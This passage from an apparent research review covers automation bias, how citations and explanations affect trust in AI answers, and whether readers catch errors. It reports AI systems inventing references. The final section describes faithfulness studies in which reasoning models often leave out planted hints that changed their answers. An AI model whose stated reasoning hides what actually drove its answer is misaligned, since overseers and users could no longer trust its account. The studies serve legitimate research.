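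This account fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts and novices alike made these errors, and that simple practice or training didn't eliminate them. Other training may still help, but telling people to be careful and letting them practise won't solve the problem.

Making people answerable for their performance has also had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in simulated flights with a modern computerized cockpit. Placing extra demands on some pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the study doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would make them more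 careful.

The same pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing signals that had never appeared, because they expected them. If readers do something similar, some who say they checked a claim may sincerely remember a check they never made. This would be hard to detect with a survey.

Specific warnings can help. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warned students checked its source summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit. A warning won't help the readers who most need it if people ignore it whenever they already trust the tool.

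Even high stakes may not stop people from deferring to a machine. Scientific American also describes a simulation inspired by drone warfare, in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. Participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed. Nobody was in real danger, but the researchers believe the participants took the task seriously.

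### Following a faulty chatbot

Unlike flight aids, which issue short alerts, chatbots can explain their advice in fluent prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond when that advice is wrong. Participants worked on seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

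Participants with access to a chatbot could consult or ignore it. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a much older model than those now available, but its age hardly matters here because the researchers controlled whether its answers were right.

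In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The last column of the table gives the gap $a_T - a_F$ from the test described earlier, in percentage points.

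| Experiment and condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Without reward or feedback, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. Under time pressure, they followed wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, although the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance.

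The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who followed the faulty chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The change in correct answers is a better measure of the harm. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including the puzzles for which they never consulted it. Access to a faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and access to a correct one raised it by about 25.

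The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. A related paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that this reluctance occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

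**Reward and feedback.** In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other group rejected 20%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

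This is the most encouraging result in these experiments, but it has limits. Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback only together, so we don't know which of them helped. Part of the gain came from thinking harder, since the paid group also did much better without the chatbot (64% correct against 42%). And when the chatbot was wrong, the paid group solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, well below its 64% without the chatbot. Readers of research reports don't get this kind of feedback. A patient may wait months to learn whether a claim about a treatment was right, or may never find out.

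Participants in the experiments could find the chatbot's mistake by thinking about the puzzle, but lay readers of a report have to go to another source to find an error in, say, a list of a drug's side effects. That makes the results more worrying for lay users. But the chatbot showed no links, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a visible source would have made people more careful.

People also varied widely in how much they relied on the AI. In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer. In the second, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. They avoided its errors but also missed its correct answers.

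### When people reject good advice

Other research has found people too reluctant to rely on machines. In a 2015 paper that Shaw and Nave cite, Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people became less willing to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster they could choose instead. People seem to forgive mistakes more readily when a person makes them than when an algorithm does.

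This tendency mostly appears when people can see a system's errors, whereas automation bias, its apparent opposite, mostly appears when they can't. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm's forecasts alongside the actual outcomes, so its errors were obvious. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told participants which answers were wrong, and they kept deferring to the chatbot. Seymour and colleagues cite similar research on chatbots, in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early on later underestimated it.

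Seeing errors doesn't always make people reject a tool altogether. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants received feedback on every puzzle and became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, possibly because they could examine each answer itself. A person judging a forecast has little to go on except the algorithm's record. In terms of the test, aversion lowers both $a_T$ and $a_F$, while useful scepticism lowers mainly $a_F$. Some academics in the City St George's study had come across invented references and responded by checking references more carefully while continuing to use the tools.

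Attitudes to AI also matter. In a study that Nightingale co-authored, people classified images after being given advice that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, people with a favourable view of AI performed worse than sceptics. There was no such difference among those who believed it came from humans.

Readers are more likely to trust AI research reports too much than too little, because the links usually open even when the pages don't support the claims. Broken links might put readers off a report even if its claims were correct, but readers are more likely to see a report with working links and hidden errors.

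### Professionals who didn't check

In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte, a consulting firm, would refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the use of automated penalties in the welfare system. The report contained references to academic works that don't exist and an invented quote from a court judgment. Deloitte replaced the report with a corrected version and disclosed in it that a generative AI system had been used. The government department said the substance of the report and its recommendations hadn't changed.

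Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors, which neither Deloitte nor the department had caught before publication. One of the invented references credited a professor at his university with a book outside her field, and he had never heard of it. Like the academics described above, he noticed the error because it clashed with something he knew. A lay user without that knowledge would have seen a plausible title credited to a real professor.

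The best running count of such failures is a database of cases in which courts have addressed AI errors, maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. When Scientific American wrote about it around mid-2026, it had more than 1,400 entries from the previous three years, including filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves. Charlotin said growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. At that pace, the database has probably passed 1,700 entries as of October 2026.

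Some lawyers repeat the mistake after a court has caught them. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney whose briefs cited numerous cases that didn't exist. After learning that he had cited an invented precedent in one filing, he promised in writing not to do it again. According to one of the justices, the next sentence of that document cited more nonexistent cases.

Misplaced confidence in the tool, perhaps combined with a deadline, explains this better than the time needed to check. A lawyer can look up a case name in a legal database within minutes, and citing an invented case can lead to a fine, a dismissed appeal and public embarrassment. By the formula above, the check is clearly worth the time unless the lawyer thinks an error is almost impossible.

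We can't use the count to work out what share of lawyers skip their checks, because nobody knows how many use AI and verify everything. It also includes only the errors that someone noticed. Court filings get unusually close scrutiny, since the opposing side has a strong reason to look up the cases and a judge may also check them. A patient reading a report on statins at home has no opposing side to look up the sources.

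## Do citations raise trust only where it is deserved?

Citations can also raise trust where it isn't deserved. They make people trust AI answers slightly more on average, and one bad link among several doesn't noticeably reduce that trust. Since most readers open few links or none, much of the effect probably comes from seeing that links are there. But in an experiment that measured which answers people accepted, good sources led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

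### The same answers with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of changing only the links. In March and April 2024 they recruited 4,927 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone read Google's AI-generated answers to the same nine questions. Five were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four covered inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. Each answer was two or three short paragraphs long.

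One group of 814 people saw only the text, and another group of 785 saw the same text with clickable references. After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

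References raised the trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points. The gain in trust is small, equivalent to one reader in eleven raising their score by a full point. Another group saw a made-up percentage of users who had found the answer helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when that percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95.

The effect of references is also less certain than the main analysis suggests. That analysis puts the probability of such a result arising by chance below 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't account for each person giving nine ratings. In a stricter test, the researchers randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times. Differences as large as the observed ones appeared in 3.0% of the reassignments for trust and 4.4% for sharing.

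For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer, replacing one reference with a bad link. Five of these links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Participants in the reference group saw three answers with a bad link and four without. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, and willingness to share was 0.01 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

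Li and Aral conclude that even invented, invalid or broken references create trust. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they never tested an answer in which every link was bad. Their estimate for irrelevant links is also too imprecise to rule out a drop in trust larger than the 0.09-point gain. Participants weren't necessarily wrong to keep trusting an answer with a broken link, since the text can still be true.

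References raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who didn't work in technology, and Democrats. The difference by education is a concern for lay users, although a degree is weak evidence that someone is an expert on the topic.

In separate analyses of the nine topics, trust rose significantly for only three: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. It did not rise significantly for vaccines, the topic closest to personal medical advice.

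Two of Google's answers were wrong. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google listed measures against deflation (falling prices), such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The other answer, about a vaccine, recommended a booster every ten years for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range.

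References significantly raised trust in the wrong inflation answer, which suggests that they can increase $a_F$, the share of false claims that readers accept. But this was only one answer, and the researchers didn't classify the others as true or false, which would be hard to do for a policy debate. The experiment therefore can't show whether references narrowed or widened the gap $a_T - a_F$.

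Participants who saw references made 0.33 more clicks and spent 5.9 more seconds on each answer. The click count covers the whole page, including the rating buttons, so it doesn't show how many people opened a link. Six extra seconds is too short to find a passage on an unfamiliar page. The extra time was concentrated in the first three answers. Even on the first answer, which people studied longest, a bad link made no significant difference to trust.

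A separate group of 817 people saw answers without references but with some sentences highlighted. Green meant that Google had found similar content online, and orange meant that it had found content likely to differ, or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18.

Li and Aral conclude that people trust an answer less when they can see how certain the system is, whether its certainty is high or low. But no participant saw green highlighting alone; they saw either both colours or only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange, so the orange-only answers account for most of the drop. Orange marked claims that conflicted with evidence online, so lower trust may have been deserved. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted only the orange sentences or everything.

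### Links chosen at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) went further in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* and replaced all of an answer's links. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each, on anything they liked, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For others, they were chosen at random from the links found for other people's questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about office software.

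People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. In public votes between chatbots, however, people favour answers with more citations.

According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. But participants trusted answers with random links significantly less than answers with relevant ones. Li and Aral may have missed such an effect because they replaced only one link per answer.

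It is unclear how participants noticed the random links. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (10%). But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, and a single irrelevant link may have made them suspicious of later answers. Chance may also have played a part, because the analysis appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent.

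The study can't show whether citations improved readers' judgment, because nobody scored the answers as true or false. Distrusting an answer with a random link can also be a mistake. If a reader rejects a correct answer about the Moon because its link leads to office software, $a_T$ falls.

### Choosing between a better and a worse answer

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 paid online workers pairs of answers and asked which one they trusted more. In each pair, an AI system had written the better answer from relevant documents. The worse answer either covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory alone.

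Workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). Their comments suggest that they often preferred the worse answer because it was clearer, gave more practical advice or included specific examples, whether or not those examples were true.

The researchers then showed the same pairs with truthful notes about each answer's quality, and the workers chose the better answer in 165 of 300 comparisons (55%). Each of the three types of note was used in 100 comparisons. Workers switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 cases when shown links from individual statements to their sources, 23 when shown a list of source passages, and 19 when shown notes about missing information. The researchers write in the introduction that source attribution (the list of passages) had the strongest effect, but the statement-level links changed slightly more choices. The three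 counts are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

Sources seemed to matter to workers mainly for factual questions. One wrote that an answer's numbers couldn't be verified without citations. Workers largely ignored sources on matters of taste, and one commented that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". These comments are weak evidence at best, because the researchers didn't assign sources at random to factual and subjective questions, and six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons.

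The improvement from 28% to 55% shows that people can use honest information about sources. But the researchers made the task much easier than reading a real report. Where the worse answer had no sources, its note warned readers, for example, that the answer had "no traceable origin". An AI research report gives no such warning. "Better" also meant better sourced or more complete, not necessarily true, so this experiment doesn't measure $a_T$ or $a_F$ either.

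### When sources improved judgment

The strongest evidence for citations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each question correctly. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time.

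Theta's answers came with three links, an explanation, both or neither. Participants could open the links but weren't allowed to search the web themselves. The linked pages were all real and relevant, and generally accurate, so a participant who opened one could often find out when Theta was wrong.

With only two possible answers, agreeing with Theta meant accepting its claim. The researchers' figures therefore give $a_T$ and $a_F$ directly:

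| Theta's answer came with | Accepted correct answers ($a_T$) | Accepted wrong answers ($a_F$) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The negative gaps reflect the choice of questions, since the wrong answers were the more tempting ones, so the important result is how the gap changes when sources are added. It widened by about 16 points for bare answers and about 8 points for answers with an explanation. The 8-point figure is more relevant to research reports, which always contain supporting detail, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

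Sources therefore passed the test, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers. The invented report from earlier had 32 true claims and 8 false ones. If the rates in the two rows with explanations applied to it, adding sources would reduce the reader's average number of false beliefs from 6.6 to 6.2 and raise the number of true ones from 25.0 to 25.6. The share of the reader's beliefs that are false would fall from about 21% to 19%.

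Sources can make wrong answers seem better justified even when people accept fewer of them. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well Theta justified each answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, sources raised this rating from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, yet participants accepted 68% of those answers instead of 78%. A study of trust that measured only the ratings would have suggested that sources made people easier to mislead.

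The same could be true of the other experiments. In the studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues, citations raised trust, but they may have made people more impressed by an answer without making them more likely to accept a false claim in it. The results show that people respond to citations they haven't checked, but not that those people end up with more false beliefs.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found an effect in the same direction as Kim's, this time in data analysis. It tested citations that opened the steps of the analysis behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than without an explanation, and incorrect claims as less accurate.

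### Does checking lower trust, or do doubters check more?

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they already doubt the answer. But participants could check citations before rating their trust, so a bad link could also have caused the doubt.

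Answers with random links that someone had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference could be due to chance. Checking may have removed any trust the random links had added, or the people who checked may have been more sceptical from the start.

Kim's data help separate the two explanations. When Theta was right, people who opened a source rated Theta's justification at 5.04, and those who didn't rated it at 5.29. Opening an accurate page shouldn't make a correct answer look worse, so this gap suggests that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. When Theta was wrong, the study's averages imply ratings of about 4.1 and 4.9, a gap about three times as large, which suggests that checking also reveals errors. Both explanations are probably partly right, but people chose whether to click, so other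 differences between the two groups could also contribute to the gaps.

Checking sources helped, but participants who opened one still usually answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong, even though the pages were real and relevant. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.

A pilot study from Seoul National University appears to show a much stronger effect of checking. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer had a link to either a supporting source or an unrelated one. When participants opened the source, they accepted 58% of the answers if it was supporting and 16% if it was unrelated.

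The study's other figures make this hard to believe. Participants accepted 55% of all answers with unrelated links. That would mean they accepted about 99% of the ones they didn't check, compared with about 62% of the unchecked answers with supporting links. They couldn't tell the two kinds of answers apart without opening the source, so the figures may contain a mistake. Sohn and colleagues also don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't calculate $a_T$ or $a_F$ from their results.

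### How well the results apply to long reports

None of these experiments used a long research report. The answers they used ranged from a single sentence to a few paragraphs. Even short AI answers can now have many links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median of eight references per summary across 7,583 of Google's AI summaries. One bad link is easier to miss among 60 than among a handful, but a reader who opens several links in a long report also has more chances to find a bad one.

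The topic may also affect how much citations raise trust. Many people already have firm views on gun control or immigration, and references didn't significantly raise trust in those answers. Someone reading about an unfamiliar disease has fewer opinions about it and may give citations more weight. The vaccine answer doesn't support this idea, but it is only one answer.

Most participants were paid to read answers to questions they hadn't asked, and mistakes had no consequences for them. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine has more reason to open the links. But Kim's participants knew they had to answer each question and could click on the sources, which may have made them more careful than someone skimming a report at home.

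Much of the evidence also dates from 2024, and people may have grown warier since. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants described sources as proof, but several had come across invented or inaccessible links and doubted that AI could reliably provide real ones. The project's later experiment with 5,151 people found that source labels had only small effects.

The biggest obstacle to applying Kim's result to actual reports is the quality of their links. The experiment used real, relevant and generally accurate pages, while the links in those reports often don't support the claims. Readers can't use a page to correct a claim it doesn't mention. If the page contains the same error, a reader who opens it may believe the false claim more firmly.

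## Do explanations help readers catch errors?

Explanations usually make readers accept more of an AI system's answers, both right and wrong. An explanation helps readers catch a mistake when it makes the mistake easy to see, but written explanations like those in a research report often don't make mistakes easy to see.

An explanation here means any reasons given with an answer, such as supporting details, a step-by-step argument or a display of the model's "thinking". Explanations could help readers catch errors if wrong answers come with bad reasons and readers notice them. They also seem easier to check than sources, because readers don't have to open another page.

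### Explanations that raise agreement

Early experiments seemed to support this hope, but people may have improved simply by deferring to the AI. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with help from an AI that highlighted words in the reviews. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight such experiments, and in every one the AI alone did better than people with its help.

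For their own experiment, they used AI models about as accurate as people, so that blindly agreeing with the AI wouldn't improve accuracy. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

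On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was the same on the LSAT questions, where the explanations were short arguments written by a person. In terms of the earlier test, the explanations raised both $a_T$ and $a_F$.

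The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights for its chosen answer did about 5% better than those who saw only the recommendation and confidence. Most people could avoid the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's errors and started to ignore it.

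### Making a check cheaper than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier experiments had used the wrong kind of task. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. For example, someone who has to read a whole passage to check an AI's answer about it could just as easily answer the question alone. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, a useful explanation lowers $c$, the effort of checking, or raises $d$, the probability that the check reveals an error.

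Five studies tested this with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following it.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a maze that large takes much longer than following a highlighted route, so the explanation saved them more effort than in the smaller mazes.

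The format of the explanation also mattered. People who got the same route in words ("left, up, right") accepted as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation. The 15 people who saw a version in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong suggestions, although the group is too small to show that this would always work. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, in line with Shaw and Nave's results on reward and feedback.

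These studies show that explanations can help readers catch errors, but under conditions that research reports rarely meet. The researchers gave every wrong suggestion a visible flaw, but a system can misread a medical trial and still produce a summary with no visible flaw. Most explanations in reports are also more like the written directions than the highlighted line, because the reader has to match each sentence to something on another page.

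*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed such a check and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

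Five of the explanations let people check the AI's answer, including the highlighted mazes and two sets of trivia-style questions. In all five cases, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 explanations, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people gained in those cases even when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

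The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after their results had appeared, and deciding whether an explanation "allows" a check involves judgment. A fairer test would classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

They compare useful explanations to solutions of some mathematical puzzles, which are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to find out whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring link by link. But a failed check doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, another route might still lead to the same exit. Similarly, a report's conclusion may be true even if a reader finds that the argument for it is bad.

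Readers can confirm when a drug was approved from a sentence quoted from a trusted source, but many questions have no quick check. For example, nothing on the page can settle whether a company will be profitable in five years or whether a defendant will commit another crime, which was the task in several of the 29 results.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write more detailed explanations than highlighted words or maze routes. Kim and colleagues tested such explanations in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta. As the rates given earlier show, adding an explanation raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, with or without sources. The gap between the two acceptance rates, $a_T - a_F$, widened by about 6 points without sources and narrowed by about 2 with them, so the explanations mainly persuaded readers rather than helping them catch errors.

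Readers couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones just by reading them. When no sources were shown, they rated the justifications for correct and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. This is less surprising given that the researchers had asked ChatGPT, in the same words, why each answer was correct, and it produced a plausible paragraph for both. If a model can argue for either answer, readers can't judge which is right from the fact that it offers an argument.

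Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed mistakes. When Theta was wrong and showed no sources, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that readers couldn't solve themselves. High school graduates judged AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

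The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The shares of wrong answers that people accepted, given below, are derived from the study's accuracy figures.

| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers ($a_T$) | Accepted wrong answers ($a_F$) | Gap, in points |
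|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the full reasoning and the one-sided argument merely persuaded them. Their figures don't fully support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with the arguments for and against. Readers of the full reasoning accepted more wrong answers than readers of the arguments for and against, but rejected fewer correct ones.

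Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so even differences of ten points between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The study justifies testing two-sided explanations on more people, but it doesn't show which kind of explanation is best.

**Explanations compared with the source.** Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, ran the comparison closest to reading a research report. They asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. The facts included a study's location, main finding and recommendations, and about 30% of them were wrong.

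One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted the answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, those averages imply the following rates:

| What readers could consult | Time per correct judgment | Accepted correct answers ($a_T$) | Accepted wrong answers ($a_F$) | Gap, in points |
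|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 90.9% | 26.3% | 65 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84.1% | 19.3% | 65 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98.1% | 59.5% | 39 |

Readers with the explanation were the fastest, but they caught only about 40% of the errors. Readers with the article caught about 74%, and those with the paragraphs about 81%. The paragraphs took less time than the article, but readers who used them also rejected more correct answers.

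This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the article and 80.8% with the explanation. The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance. A reader who accepted every answer would still have scored about 70%, because most of the answers were right. The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to tell from overall accuracy that its readers have stopped catching errors.

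The experiment was not an entirely fair test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. The result is weak evidence of how a model asked to look for errors would have done. It is more relevant to research reports, whose text is meant to support their own conclusions.

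Explanations may do more harm when the answers are complex. For short answers, such as a place name, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, readers with the explanation were less accurate than those with the full article. Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, it matters for research reports because their main conclusions are nearly always summaries.

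The explanations also raised readers' trust in the AI behind the answers to 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for readers with the article. But readers who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other readers trusted the article or the paragraphs.

### Why a clear explanation feels like understanding

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and they often realize this only when they try to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a study of who is most prone to the illusion, describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002).

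Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, they rated their understanding lower. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

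One reason may be that we confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel they understand Bluetooth without knowing anything about radio waves. Similarly, a patient who reads that a drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels may feel they understand the drug. But they don't know enough to tell whether the next sentence, about people with kidney disease, is wrong.

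An explanation can strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* says learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding after someone explains a topic to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, argues that search engines and AI add to the problem, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they consider the source authoritative. Rozenblit and Keil studied everyday objects, so applying their result to AI reports is an inference, though a plausible one.

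Readers may also mistake fluent writing for quality. Kim and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people found explanations with little content compelling, and in which superficial features mattered more to people with little time or knowledge. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly cites research in which users often judged a model's reasoning by how plausible it looked rather than whether it was correct. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so the clarity that helps a lay user follow a report may also make its errors more convincing.

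### Is the displayed reasoning the real reasoning?

Some readers also treat an explanation as a record of how the system reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as at least partly accurate accounts of its process. Similarly, one took a citation as a sign that the information had come from that source. But some systems, like Anthropic's, add citations only after writing the report.

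Reasoning models make this belief more tempting because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their reasoning is faithful if it describes what influenced the answer. But the reasoning is also generated text, and training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward an accurate account of how the model reached them.

Researchers test faithfulness by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

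*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this share better than model size did. The exact rates depend on the classification method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases.

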